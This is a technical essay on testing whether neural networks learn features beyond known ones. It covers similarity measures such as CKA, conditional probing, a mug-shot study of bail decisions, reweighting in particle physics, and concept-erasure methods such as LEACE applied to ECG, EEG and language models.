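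Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, measured how much they had to damage a network's layer to change a similarity score substantially. They used BERT, a language network, and a probe that classified sentences as positive or negative. They deleted principal components from BERT's last layer, smallest first, until the score showed a bigger difference between the damaged layer and the original than between two BERTs with different random starts. With the similarity score CKA, they had to delete 97 per cent of the components. By then the probe's accuracy had dropped from 80 to 63 per cent, where guessing gives 50.

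A version of CCA that weights directions by their importance detected the removal much sooner, after 55 per cent of the components had gone and accuracy had fallen to 75 per cent. But it was also sensitive to differences that should hardly matter. By this measure, the seventh layers of two BERTs with different random starts were further apart than the seventh layer and any other layer of the same network. The best compromise in these tests was an older measure, orthogonal Procrustes distance, which rotates one table to fit the other as closely as possible and measures the gap that remains. It still detected the removal only after 85 per cent of the components had gone and accuracy had fallen to 70 per cent.

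The CKA score did not change until the probe had lost over half of its margin above chance, so a network could gain or lose a small new feature with little effect on the score.

 

Similarity measures can also be checked against cases where the answer is known. *ReSi* (2024), a benchmark for such measures, tests whether models with similar layers make similar predictions. It also builds groups of models that should be alike within a group and different across groups. This second approach would suit ECGs well. A researcher could train some networks on labels that depend only on the known features and others on labels that also depend on a planted extra pattern, then check whether the measure separates the two groups.

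### What to compare a score with

Even unrelated tables rarely score zero. If two tables of pure random numbers each have n rows and d columns, linear CKA comes out near d/(n + d). With 1,024 of each, that is 0.5. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that this inflation grows with the width of the networks, and they propose a simple remedy. Shuffle the rows of one table, so that each recording's learned features sit beside another recording's known features, and compute the score again. After a few hundred shuffles, take a threshold that only 5 per cent of the shuffled scores exceed. The corrected score is

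(observed − threshold) / (1 − threshold)

or zero if the observed score falls below the threshold. An observed CKA of 0.6 with a threshold of 0.5 becomes 0.2.

Researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the best match. This also inflates the score, because the highest of many chance results is higher than a typical one, and deeper networks have more pairs to search. Gröger and colleagues therefore repeat the whole search on each shuffled copy. Shuffling would matter little for the Mayo networks, where the 50,000 test recordings far outnumber the columns, but it would matter more for the many medical datasets with only a few hundred patients.

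Shuffling rules out chance, but it can't show that training produced the similarity. That requires a comparison with an untrained network of the same design, as it does for a probe. Kornblith and colleagues found that networks trained on two different image collections had similar early layers, and that both were much less similar to untrained networks. Attia and colleagues reported no such baseline, so it is unclear how many of their 13 and 15 strong correlations an untrained network would have matched. A second trained copy with different starting weights also helps, because it gives an idea of how large a difference has to be to be meaningful.

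### When separate networks learn similar things

Features that many separately trained networks learn are less likely to be accidents of one training run. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue that networks with different designs, data and goals are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, which they liken to Plato's ideal forms.

Their main measure is the overlap between nearest neighbours. For each input, find the k inputs that one network places closest to it, do the same for the other network, and compute the share that appears on both lists:

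overlap = average over inputs of |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k

Among 78 vision networks, those that did well on more tasks had representations more similar to one another. The representations of better language models were also closer to those of better vision models, measured on Wikipedia pictures and their captions. Huh and colleagues suggest that few representations can serve many tasks at once, that larger networks are more likely to find the best one, and that training favours simple solutions.

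The highest overlap between language and vision was 0.16, so the two networks shared, on average, between one and two of the ten neighbours for each input. Chance would give about 0.01 with 1,024 inputs, so the similarity is real, but most of the neighbours differ. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap from a full match is noise or a sign of major differences. They also limit their argument to systems trained for many tasks and accept that a special-purpose network may take shortcuts, so their hypothesis does not cover a network that only estimates age from ECGs.

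In *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (2025), Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues looked for the same pattern in 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins. Some models took text strings as input, and others took the three-dimensional positions of atoms. Models that predicted the energy of materials more accurately had representations more similar to those of the best-performing model. Even models that took molecules as text had representations somewhat similar to those of models that used atomic positions. The researchers take this to suggest that the models are learning a common representation of physical reality.

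Their other results suggest that part of the similarity comes from shared training data. On familiar materials, models with different designs but the same training data were more alike than models with the same design but different data. On much larger, unfamiliar molecules, nearly all the models performed poorly yet represented very similar information, which Edamadaka and colleagues describe as a collapse onto a representation that lacks key chemical detail. High similarity can therefore mean that models have captured the same structure or that they have all missed it. Good performance also does not require the common representation, since one model, MACE-OFF, predicted small molecules well while remaining unlike the other strong models.

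Gröger and colleagues re-examined the vision and language evidence with their shuffling correction, on 204 pairs of models. The correction lowered the correlation between a language model's ability and its CKA with vision models from 0.86 to 0.45, and they found no systematic rise in corrected CKA with model size. The correlation for nearest-neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. Networks increasingly place the same inputs next to each other, but there is little evidence that the overall layout of their representations is converging.

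This correction probably doesn't change the main result on scientific models. Edamadaka and colleagues relied largely on a neighbour-based measure, sampled 50,000 structures from each large dataset and used only each model's last hidden layer, so a search over layers could not have inflated their scores. The correction is more likely to affect their trend for small molecules, because that trend uses a global measure on 1,000 structures.

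Other critics accept that representations are similar but dispute what the similarity means. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out that nobody agrees on what the networks are supposed to converge to. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) objects that representations cannot converge to the proposed endpoint, a probability distribution over events in the world, because it is not itself a representation.

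*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that measures based on covariance cannot determine what a representation is about when several things vary together. This objection matters most for new features. Suppose a direction in two ECG networks rises with the height of the R wave. It might track the height itself, the thickness of the heart muscle, or how close the electrodes sit to the heart. If all three rise together in the data, the networks will match perfectly whichever one the direction tracks. The paper recommends studying how a representation is used in a task, which is similar to the intervention tests described earlier.

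Similarity between networks also can't settle whether a feature is new, because the calculation doesn't include the set of known features. The Mayo age and sex networks both encode heart rate, so they share a rediscovered feature. Two networks could equally share a pattern that no cardiologist has described, or an artefact of the recording equipment. Networks can also score as similar while relying on different features. If each has heart rate with a variance of 99 and its own independent direction with a variance of 1, the CKA between them is again about 0.9999, even if each bases its predictions entirely on its own small direction.

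Comparisons between networks would be more informative if they accounted for the known features. A researcher could fit each network's learned features from the known set, subtract the fitted part and compare what remains, using shuffled recordings as a baseline. Any similarity above that baseline would suggest that the networks share structure beyond the known features, provided that the fitted model was flexible enough to capture nonlinear combinations of those features.

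## Measuring what the known features leave unexplained

A network's learned representation can closely resemble the known features even when its predictions rely on something outside them, so researchers also need to measure prediction directly. They predict the target from the known features, then add the learned representation and measure how much the predictions improve on new cases. This improvement, called the residual, is the part of the network's predictive power that the known features don't account for. Its size depends on which models make the predictions.

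### Information that a model can use

Ordinary information theory ignores the computation needed to extract information. Xu and colleagues give the example of an intercepted encrypted message. In theory it contains a great deal of information about an opponent's plans, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it, but it is almost useless until it is decrypted. The amount of usable information therefore depends on the class of models, called V here, chosen to extract it.

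The definition starts with a penalty for bad predictions. A model gives each possible outcome a probability, and the penalty is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the outcome that occurred. If that probability was 50 per cent, the penalty is 1 bit. At 25 per cent it is 2 bits, and at 90 per cent about 0.15 bits. Then

H_V(Y|X) = the lowest average penalty that any model in V can reach when it predicts Y from X

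I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X)

where H_V(Y) is the lowest average penalty without X. The difference, I_V(X→Y), is the usable information that X provides about Y. If V contains every possible model, this is ordinary mutual information. If V contains only linear models with errors of a fixed size, it is proportional to R². An R² from a linear model is therefore already a measure of usable information.

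Computation can create usable information, as decryption does. A learned feature that only recombines known features can therefore look new if V is too weak to compute it, as linear models were in the two-coin example. Running the test with a linear V and then with a flexible one roughly shows how much of an apparent addition is only a new combination of known features.

### Why subtracting two scores misleads

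Many studies score the known features, score the network separately and subtract. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, proposed a better comparison. They train one probe on the baseline alone and another on the baseline and the learned representation together, and take the difference. With the known set F as the baseline and the learned representation Z, the formula is

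I_V(Z→Y|F) = H_V(Y|F) − H_V(Y|F, Z)

This is the conditional mutual information used earlier to define new information, restricted to models in V. To keep the two probes the same size, Hewitt and colleagues replace the representation with zeros in the baseline-only probe.

Suppose a study finds these amounts of usable information about a disease:

| Input to the model | Usable information |
|---|---|
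| Known set | 0.6 bits |
| Learned representation | 0.5 bits |
| Both | 0.8 bits |

Conditional probing gives 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 bits, so the network adds a third to what the known set provides. The known set adds 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 bits to what the network provides. Subtracting the separate scores gives 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1 bits, which wrongly suggests that the network adds nothing. The result is negative because the subtraction also deducts the information that the network lacks and the known set already supplies.

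A positive difference between separate scores is more informative, because the network must add at least that much to the known features. A model that receives both inputs can ignore one of them, so it does at least as well as the network alone. If the network had scored 0.7 bits here, it would have added at least 0.1 bits.

Hewitt and colleagues tried the method on ELMo, a language network with one layer that represents each word by itself and two more that add context. They looked for parts of speech, such as whether "run" is a noun or a verb, and used the word-by-word layer as the baseline. With subtraction, the first context layer scored 0.20 bits and the second 0.16, which suggested that the network had lost some of the information between them. Conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20, so about half of the apparent loss was information that the word itself already provided. In RoBERTa,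 a larger network with twelve context layers, part-of-speech information beyond what the word provided also lasted into much deeper layers than subtraction had suggested. For two of the other properties they tested, names and sentiment, the choice of method made little difference.

### How much there was to explain

An addition of 0.2 bits may be large or small, depending on how predictable the target is. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring the Completeness of Economic Models*, deal with this by placing a theory between a naive guess and the best achievable prediction:

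completeness = (E_naive − E_theory) / (E_naive − E_best)

Each E is an average prediction error on new cases. E_best is the lowest error any rule could achieve with the same features. To estimate it, the economists use a lookup table with one row for each combination of feature values, and predict that a new case will have the average outcome of its row. The table doesn't depend on a formula, so with enough cases in each row, no rule based on the same features can do much better.

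Their 2019 version, *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, applies this to 8,906 answers from 179 students, who stated the smallest certain payment they would take in place of each of 50 gambles:

| Prediction | Squared error | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Average payout of the gamble | 103.81 | 0% |
| Expected utility theory | 99.67 | 11% |
| Cumulative prospect theory | 67.38 | 95% |
| Lookup table | 65.58 | 100% |

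Cumulative prospect theory, which allows people to weight probabilities unevenly and treat gains and losses differently, removes only about 35 per cent of the naive error. It is still 95 per cent complete, because nearly all the remaining error arises from different people giving different answers about the same gamble, which no formula based on the prizes and their probabilities could predict. Better predictions would need new features, such as how each person had valued other gambles.

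In another of their experiments, people tried to write random-looking strings of eight coin flips, and the best theory for predicting the eighth flip from the first seven was only 24 per cent complete. A better formula could have extracted the missing predictive power from the same seven flips. Completeness therefore helps to distinguish a new combination of known features from new information. A network that beats an existing theory but not the lookup table may only have found a better way to combine the known features, while one that beats a reliable lookup table must be using information beyond those features.

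The method needs many cases in each row of the table. Seven coin flips have 128 possible sequences, and the experiment had 21,975 strings, or about 170 per sequence. With 245 ECG measurements, nearly every patient would have their own row, so researchers have to use a flexible model instead of the table. If this model falls short of the best achievable prediction, the theory will look more complete than it is. The score also depends on which cases are used. One theory of how people play unfamiliar games was 67 or 68 per cent complete on two sets of games and 97 per cent complete on a third.

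Economists also worry that a theory could score well just because it can fit almost anything. *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* (2020) therefore reports completeness together with restrictiveness, which reflects how many conceivable patterns a theory rules out. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026) lowers a theory's score if many of its possible settings fit badly. Both approaches make sense for judging theories, but a student model in a residual test is meant to extract everything the known set contains, so flexibility is an advantage as long as the model still predicts new cases well.

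### Judges and photographs

In the United States, a judge decides within a day or two of an arrest whether the defendant will wait for trial in jail or at home. By law, the decision should depend on the risk that the defendant will flee or be arrested again. Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024), in *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, trained a network to predict these decisions from mug shots in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina. The network reached an AUC of 0.625 with the mug shot alone and 0.780 when they added the charge, prior record, age and gender. Judges jailed the quarter of defendants with the highest predictions 20.4 percentage points more often than the quarter with the lowest. The gap in jailing rates between people arrested for violent and nonviolent crimes was only 4.8 points.

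The set of known features had to cover earlier research on faces. It contained gender, age, race and skin tone, along with four impressions that psychologists had linked to how people treat one another: attractiveness, competence, dominance and trustworthiness. Paid participants rated the photographs for each impression.

Ludwig and Mullainathan also wanted to capture things that people notice but cannot name. They showed participants pairs of defendants matched on gender, race and age, and paid them for correctly guessing which one the judge had jailed. Participants saw the right answer after each of the 50 pairs, but they guessed correctly only 51.4 per cent of the time in the last 40.

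The known features and these guesses together explained 22 per cent of the variation in the network's predictions, and gender alone explained almost 20 per cent. The other 78 per cent might have been the network's own errors, as Ludwig and Mullainathan point out. They therefore ran a further test on what the judges had actually decided, which is the step missing from the Mayo study of age and sex. The results for 9,604 cases that the network had not trained on were:

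| Inputs to the regression | R² for judges' decisions |
|---|---|
| Known features | 0.0162 |
| Network's prediction | 0.0331 |
| Known features and network | 0.0370 |
| Known features, network and people's guesses | 0.0380 |

These R² values are tiny because judges are hard to predict. Even with the charge and criminal record, R² reached only 0.11. But adding the network to the known features more than doubled R², from 0.0162 to 0.0370, while adding the known features to the network raised it by only 0.0039. The network had thus rediscovered about three quarters of what the known features could predict. The results are also good evidence that it found information beyond the listed facial features. Ludwig and Mullainathan found similar results when they reran the main analyses on 19,009 cases that they had left untouched until the journal accepted the paper.

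The participants' guesses are a weaker check, because they were so little better than chance that they are probably a noisy record of what people can see in a face. Fifteen staff at a public defender's office and a legal aid society did much better. On 360 of their forecasts, their R² was 0.0165 and the network's was 0.0166. Combining the two sets of forecasts raised R² to 0.0338, slightly more than the sum of the separate scores, so the staff's and the network's forecasts seem to reflect almost entirely different information. Subtracting one score from the other would have hidden what the network added. With only 360 cases, these figures are imprecise.

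Ludwig and Mullainathan made pairs of artificial faces to find out what the network had learned. They trained a generator to produce realistic mug shots, then gradually altered a face to raise or lower the predicted chance of detention while keeping it realistic. They first tried the method on age, and participants picked the older face 97.8 per cent of the time. For detention, participants began near chance and reached 67 per cent after 30 pairs with feedback. When asked what differed, nearly 40 per cent described how well-groomed the person looked. Ludwig and Mullainathan then held grooming roughly constant and repeated the process, and about 22 per cent of the comments described a heavier or fuller face.

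A separate group of people rated real mug shots for grooming and facial heaviness. Judges released defendants in the top quarter for grooming 5.5 percentage points more often than those in the bottom quarter. For facial heaviness, the gap was 7 points in the same direction. These are new uses of familiar features. When asked what about a defendant's appearance mattered to judges, the legal staff mentioned grooming only a few times and facial heaviness once.

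Together, the two named features and all the earlier variables explained only 27 per cent of the variation in the network's predictions. Some of the rest may come from further features, and some must be error. The procedure also cannot produce a concept that people don't yet have, because it relies on participants to supply the name.

### Recent uses in medicine

Among recent medical studies, the 2026 work on CT scans by Holland and colleagues is the closest to conditional probing. They added learned features to 411 published markers and measured the gain, while other studies compare separate scores.

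*Computational Mapping of Reactive Stroma in Prostate Cancer Yields Interpretable, Prognostic Biomarkers* (2026) concerns changes in the tissue around prostate tumours. The best model built on predefined measurements of cell nuclei and collagen had an AUC of 0.728, against 0.85 for a deep network. The researchers interpret the gap as a sign that the network captures patterns beyond those measurements. This is reasonable, since they tried three kinds of model on the measurements. But some of the gap could come from errors in measuring the nuclei and collagen, or from signs that pathologists already use but the researchers did not measure.

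Equal scores are harder to interpret. *Masked complex non-decimated wavelet features for patient-level classification of contrast-enhanced mammography* (2026) compares 203 hand-designed descriptions of image texture with 2,048 numbers from a standard image network. Swapping one set for the other made no difference beyond chance in any of three setups. The two sets may contain the same information, or they may score the same for different reasons, as the legal staff and the mug shot network did. Training a model on both sets would help settle this.

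The 2026 ECG study of sudden cardiac death, which Mullainathan co-wrote, altered artificial heartbeats much as the earlier work altered faces. According to the podcast Code & Cure, raising the predicted risk step by step produced both known warning signs and the slurred R wave that nobody had described. The slurring is therefore a good candidate for a new feature, but this result doesn't measure how much it adds to the known signs. The model's overall accuracy doesn't measure this either, because the final model also uses a prediction of ejection fraction, according to a reviewer's summary in the *Peer Review File* (2026). Cardiologists have long used ejection fraction, the share of blood that the heart's main pumping chamber pushes out with each beat, to judge how well the heart works. To measure what the slurring adds, researchers would need to score it on each ECG and test how much that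 score improves the predictions of a model that already has the known signs.

### When the student model is too weak

A residual can appear even when the network has learned nothing new, for example if the student model fails to extract everything the known set contains. The student may be too simple to express the relationship, or so complex that it fits noise in its training data and predicts new cases badly. In both cases, the network seems to add whatever the student missed.

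A larger test set makes this worse. A common way to test for an addition is to take the target and the learned feature, subtract what the known set predicts from each, and check whether the leftovers correlate. If the student misses the same pattern in both, the leftovers will share it. Suppose this produces a false correlation of 0.02. With 1,000 test cases, chance alone typically produces correlations of about 0.03, so 0.02 would not stand out. With 100,000 cases, chance produces about 0.003, and the same 0.02 looks like strong evidence of an addition. *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (2025) proves more generally that if the student's errors stay the same while the number of test cases grows, one widely used test will almost certainly report a connection that does not exist.

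The basic check is to give the student more training data and more capacity until its performance on unseen cases stops improving, and to try several kinds of model. If the residual keeps shrinking, it is too early to call any of it new. Ludwig and Mullainathan, for example, use linear formulas in their main tables but report similar results with more flexible ones.

A stronger check is to run the same residual test on a second network trained only on the known features. This network cannot contain anything else, so its residual should be zero, and any residual the test does find comes from the student's weakness. The residual of a network trained on raw data counts as evidence of new features only if it is clearly larger than this baseline.

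### When the known feature is badly measured

Suppose the target is a quantity s, such as the true length of an interval in the heartbeat, with a variance of 1. Specialists record m = s + e, where e is random measurement error with a variance of 0.25. The best prediction of s from m is 0.8m, and it explains

R² = 1 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.8

or 80 per cent of the variation. A network that reads s perfectly from the raw signal explains 100 per cent, so it seems to add 20 per cent. But it has only measured a known quantity more accurately. No student model can remove this residual, however flexible it is, because the missing information is not in the recorded numbers.

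The extra 20 per cent is technically new information relative to the recorded values, but it comes from measuring known features of the heart more accurately. A study that reports it as a new feature is mistaken, although the more accurate measurement can still be useful.

The check is to measure the known feature again. If the errors are independent, averaging several measurements reduces the noise:

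| Measurements averaged | Variance of the noise | Explained by the known feature | Apparent addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 80% | 20% |
| 2 | 0.125 | 89% | 11% |
| 4 | 0.0625 | 94% | 6% |

If the apparent addition shrinks towards zero as the measurements improve, it was measurement error, but if it levels off above zero, something else is involved. Running the same software twice on one recording doesn't help, because it makes the same mistakes both times. It would be better to have several cardiologists correct the measurements independently. Where repeat measurements are impossible, researchers can add noise to the existing ones, see how fast the apparent addition grows, and estimate what it would be with no noise. In this example, doubling the noise variance to 0.5 would raise it from 20 to 33 per cent.

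The mug shot study had this problem. Two people's ratings of how well-groomed the same defendant looked had a correlation of only 0.14, so even averages over several people were noisy. Ludwig and Mullainathan wanted to hold grooming constant while they looked for a further feature, but they had to rely on predicted grooming ratings for artificial faces, and errors in those predictions would have let grooming vary. They instead trained a new network on pairs of jailed and released defendants with the same grooming rating. Some of the resulting faces still seemed to differ slightly in grooming. The ratings of attractiveness and the other three impressions were much more reliable, at 0.87 or above on a scale where 1 means no noise, so measurement error in them probably explains little of what the network added.

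### When the known set is incomplete

A network may also seem to go beyond what specialists know because the researchers left a known feature off their list, as the Mayo team probably did with irregular heart rhythms. Researchers can check for this by having specialists draw up the list before anyone sees the results, then testing whether the residual correlates with any established quantity the list omitted.

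Nobody can be sure that a list of known features is complete, and Ludwig and Mullainathan note that the search for further controls might never end. They cleverly avoid this problem by using human guesses, which can combine everything a person notices. The method would work better with experts, whose guesses were far more accurate in their study.

Their regressions also left out the charge and criminal record, so the face might partly be a proxy for a defendant's risk of rearrest, which judges are supposed to consider. Ludwig and Mullainathan calculated that risk could explain the judges' behaviour only if the rearrest rate rose by 1.14 for each one-unit rise in the network's prediction. Among released defendants, it rose by 0.61. Nobody can observe rearrests among people in jail, but the relationship would have to be nearly five times as strong for them as for released defendants to reach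 1.14 overall, which seems unlikely.

The more features the known set contains, the harder it is to detect a new one that the network has learned. *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2026) gives the effective sample size for a standard test based on partial correlation as n − k − 3, where n is the number of cases and k the number of known features. With 300 patients and 10 known features, the effective sample size is 287, and a learned feature needs a correlation of roughly 0.12 with the part of the target that the known features leave unexplained to be distinguishable from chance. With 245 known features, the effective sample size falls to 52, and the correlation has to be about 0.28. In a small study with many known features, finding no such correlation is therefore weak evidence that the network only rediscovered known features.

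## Removing known features to see what remains

Researchers can stop a network from using a known feature and measure how much of its performance remains. If a network that can't use heart rate still recognises a disease, it has found another sign of it, which may or may not be new.

Researchers can remove a known feature by changing the training data, the training process or a trained network's representation. The first two methods require training another network, so they test what a network could learn without the feature. Only the third tests what an existing network was using.

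### Reweighting the data

Particle physicists train networks to separate signal, the collisions that produce a particle of interest, from background, the ordinary collisions that resemble them. Chang, Cohen and Ostdiek (2017), in *What is the Machine Learning?*, remove a variable m by giving each collision a weight, which sets how much it counts in training:

weight = 1 / (C × density of m at that collision's value)

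Chang and colleagues calculate the density separately for signal and background, and C is the same constant for both. Suppose that 80 of 100 signal collisions have a high mass and 20 a low one, while 30 of 100 background collisions have a high mass and 70 a low one. With C left out, each collision in these four groups has a weight of 1/80, 1/20, 1/30 or 1/70, respectively. Each group then has a total weight of 1, so knowing the mass no longer helps tell signal from background. They call this planing, after the woodworking technique for smoothing a surface.

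Researchers then train a new network on the weighted collisions. The drop in AUC measures how much the variable mattered. They can repeat the procedure with more variables until the AUC reaches 0.5, at which point the planed variables account for everything the network could use.

One test used simulated collisions in which either a photon or a hypothetical heavy particle, the Z′, turns into an electron and a positron. In the simplest version, theory says that the two cases differ only in invariant mass, the mass of the parent particle as calculated from the energies and momenta of the pair. A network that received only the energies and momenta had an AUC of 0.989. After planing in invariant mass, the AUC was 0.494, about the same as guessing. The network had rediscovered invariant mass and nothing else, which agrees with the theory.

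In another version, the Z′ interacted only with left-handed particles, which also affects how the electron and positron move along the beam. After planing in mass, a linear network still had an AUC of 0.627. Its output correlated at 0.90 with the difference in rapidity, a measure of motion along the beam, between the two particles. Planing in both mass and rapidity difference reduced the AUC to 0.524 for a linear network and 0.532 for a deep one. Chang and colleagues leave open whether the remaining performance above chance comes from physics or from noise introduced by sorting collisions into bins. Physicists already used related quantities, so this was another rediscovery, but it shows that removing one feature can help researchers find the next.

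Planing makes a variable useless by itself in the weighted data, apart from binning errors, but the variable can still be useful in combination with others. In the two-coin example, each coin is already balanced between the two labels, so planing in one coin changes nothing. A network can still predict perfectly by comparing the coins. Researchers can plane in several variables jointly, but five variables with ten bins each need 100,000 bins.

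Planing one variable can also change how well others separate signal from background. *Mass Agnostic Jet Taggers* (2019) planed jets, which are sprays of particles, by reweighting them according to their mass. One measure of a jet's shape had separated signal from background well, but it did so much less after planing because it was correlated with mass. Another measure had looked nearly identical for signal and background, but separated them better after planing. The loss of performance after planing therefore reflects both the planed variable and whatever varies with it, and some variables look useless until another is held fixed.

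### Erasing a feature from a finished representation

Deleting a probe's direction from a layer stops that probe from working, but a new probe can often read the same feature along another direction. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, therefore repeat the deletion. They train a linear probe, delete the directions it uses, and train another on what is left, until no linear probe does noticeably better than always guessing the most common answer. Then they pass the edited representation to the rest of the network and see how its predictions change.

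Deleting almost anything can harm a network, so researchers also delete the same number of random directions for comparison. They may also return the erased property to the network as a separate input and retrain the final layer. If performance recovers, losing that property is enough to explain the damage.

They tested BERT's ability to predict words. It started at 94 per cent, because in this version of the task it could see the word it had to predict:

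| Property removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Word accuracy after removal | Word accuracy after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name, such as person or place | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Grammatical relation between words | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |

The result for part of speech is good evidence that BERT used it. Probes could also detect where phrases start, but removing that information did no harm, so the last stage of the network apparently didn't need it. The figures for grammatical relations are much harder to interpret. Elazar and colleagues count these relations as important, but removing them meant deleting 738 of the layer's 768 directions, and deleting 738 random ones was nearly as destructive. Restoring the relations brought accuracy back to only 74 per cent,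 so the procedure had also removed other information.

Belrose and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, found a way to remove much less. They proved that no linear model can predict a feature better than a constant guess exactly when every number in the representation has zero covariance with the feature. For a yes-or-no feature, this means that the average representation is the same for both answers. For a continuous feature, such as the RR interval, the guarantee covers least-squares predictions. LEACE is the linear edit that meets this condition while changing the representation as little as possible. For a single feature, it comes to

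h′ = h − (w·(h − μ) / w·c) c

where μ is the average representation, w contains the weights of the least-squares probe and c contains the covariance of each of the layer's numbers with the feature. The simpler edit described earlier subtracts a multiple of w, while LEACE subtracts a multiple of c.

The difference matters even in a layer with two numbers. Suppose the first is s + n and the second is n, where s is a known feature, n is unrelated content, and both have a variance of 1. The probe recovers s exactly by subtracting the second number from the first. Deleting the probe's direction leaves both numbers equal to n + s/2, so a new probe can still predict s with an R² of 0.2. Here c is (1, 0), so LEACE subtracts s from the first number only, which leaves both numbers equal to n.

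The choice of removal method can change the conclusion. Repeated probing deleted 360 dimensions from BERT to remove part of speech, divided into 18 classes, and still left some of the information behind, while LEACE deleted 17. The damage to word prediction was greatest at layer 6 with repeated probing and at layer 11 with LEACE. Belrose and colleagues also removed part of speech from every layer of LLaMA 7B, a language model from Meta. The average penalty for its predictions rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text with LEACE and to 3.24 with an older linear method. They rightly point out that using only the older method would have made the model seem more dependent on part of speech than it was.

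### Erasing a feature during training

The 2020 study by Beer and colleagues tries to stop a network from learning known features in the first place. The network reads a raw signal and produces a learned representation Z, while ordinary software calculates the known features F. Training minimises

loss = classification error from F and Z + λ × HSIC(F, Z)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. HSIC, the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, measures how strongly F and Z depend on each other. Researchers can estimate it from n recordings as

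HSIC ≈ trace(K H L H) / n²

K is a table of how similar each pair of recordings is in the known features, and L is the same for the learned representation. H centres both tables by subtracting averages. The trace multiplies matching entries of the centred tables and adds up the products, so it is large if recordings that are alike in one table are also alike in the other. If similarity is measured by the inner product, the trace is the numerator of linear CKA, up to a constant. Other measures of similarity make HSIC sensitive to nonlinear relationships too.

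For example, suppose a known feature equals −1, 0 or 1 equally often and the network computes its square. Their correlation is zero, so a linear penalty would ignore the connection. If two values count as similar only when they are identical, HSIC becomes

HSIC = Σ (P(f, z) − P(f)P(z))²

summed over all combinations of values. Here it equals 4/27, or about 0.15. It would be zero only if the two were independent.

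The classifier receives the known features as well as the learned representation. If it received only the representation, the first part of the loss would reward the network for relearning the known features, because they predict the label well, and this would work against the penalty. When the classifier already has the known features, the network can reduce the error only by supplying something they lack. It can also learn features, such as the second coin, that help only in combination with known ones.

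Beer and colleagues applied the method to 8,482 ECG recordings, with atrial fibrillation as the target. They removed features based on the intervals between beats, features of the P wave, or both, and then tested how well the learned representation predicted the label by itself:

| Known features removed | Accuracy from the learned representation alone |
|---|---|
| None | 94% |
| Intervals | 57% |
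| P wave | 58% |
| Both | 52% |

The last figure is indistinguishable from chance, and Beer and colleagues took these results as evidence of rediscovery.

### Did the ECG network only rediscover known features?

The unconstrained network classified 89.8 per cent of recordings correctly (a separate measurement from the 94 per cent above), while the hand-made features reached 95.5 per cent. The network could still have learned new information, but its performance can be explained without it.

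The collapse to 52 per cent is weaker evidence than it looks, because the penalty would have caused most of it whatever the network could learn. Assume that the two labels are equally common and that the known features give the right answer 95.5 per cent of the time. If the representation is independent of those features, its answers can agree with theirs only half the time. It can be right when it agrees with them, or when they are wrong, so

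accuracy from Z ≤ 0.5 + 0.045 = 0.545

Even an ideal new sign of atrial fibrillation could therefore score at most 54.5 per cent after successful removal, so the observed 52 per cent should be compared with this limit, not the original 94.

When Beer and colleagues removed only the intervals, the network should ideally have learned the P waves instead, since they are a real and useful sign of atrial fibrillation. Accuracy still fell to 57 per cent, probably because any two good signs of the same disease are correlated. If each sign agrees with the diagnosis 95 per cent of the time and their errors are unrelated, the two agree with each other about 90 per cent of the time. A representation that is independent of one sign therefore has to exclude most of the information in the other. An undiscovered sign as good as the P wave would probably have been lost in the same way.

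Rediscovery is still the most plausible explanation, mainly because cardiologists diagnose atrial fibrillation from these signs and the network performed no better than the features they use. The removal experiment adds little evidence for this. Conditional probing with F and Z would be a more direct test. Researchers could also require independence only among recordings with the same label. A second sign could then survive removal if its errors were unrelated to those of the first.

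### Eye movements in sleep recordings

Beer and colleagues got a different result with electroencephalograms (EEGs), which record the brain's electrical activity through the scalp. The task was to distinguish rapid eye movement (REM) sleep from other sleep. The known features measured the signal's strength at different frequencies. Without the penalty, these features could be predicted from the learned representation with an R² of 0.72. The penalty lowered this to −0.037, slightly worse than always predicting the average, but accuracy on the sleep task stayed near 90 per cent.

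This suggests that something besides the listed frequency features is useful for recognising REM sleep. But always answering "non-REM" would score about 80 per cent, so the network's 90 per cent means it made only about half as many errors as that rule. The R² also reflects only what the chosen probe could detect, and a more powerful probe might have found traces of the frequency features.

The researchers attribute the remaining performance to signs of eye movements in the EEG. The frequency features did not capture this information, but sleep scientists already knew about these movements and named REM sleep after them. The experiment shows that the method can lead researchers to a pattern missing from their list of features.

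### How completely can a feature be erased?

Linear removal can leave much of the information about a feature behind. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) used LEACE to remove facial attributes from the representations of four image networks, across 85 pairs of attributes. On new photographs, linear models then had average AUCs of only 0.54 to 0.55 for the erased attribute, while small neural networks had AUCs of 0.86 to 0.90. A linear probe trained and tested on the data used to fit LEACE will score exactly 0.5 by construction, so it cannot detect the information that remains.

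Nonlinear methods do better but offer fewer guarantees. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) found that a suitable classifier could still partly recover attributes that earlier nonlinear methods had supposedly removed (*Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*). Their method gradually reduces HSIC, a measure of statistical dependence. They note that estimating HSIC from limited data requires assuming that the dependence is reasonably smooth, so the method could miss a very irregular relationship. Erasure did less damage in more capable language models, which they attribute to a clearer separation between the unwanted attribute and other content.

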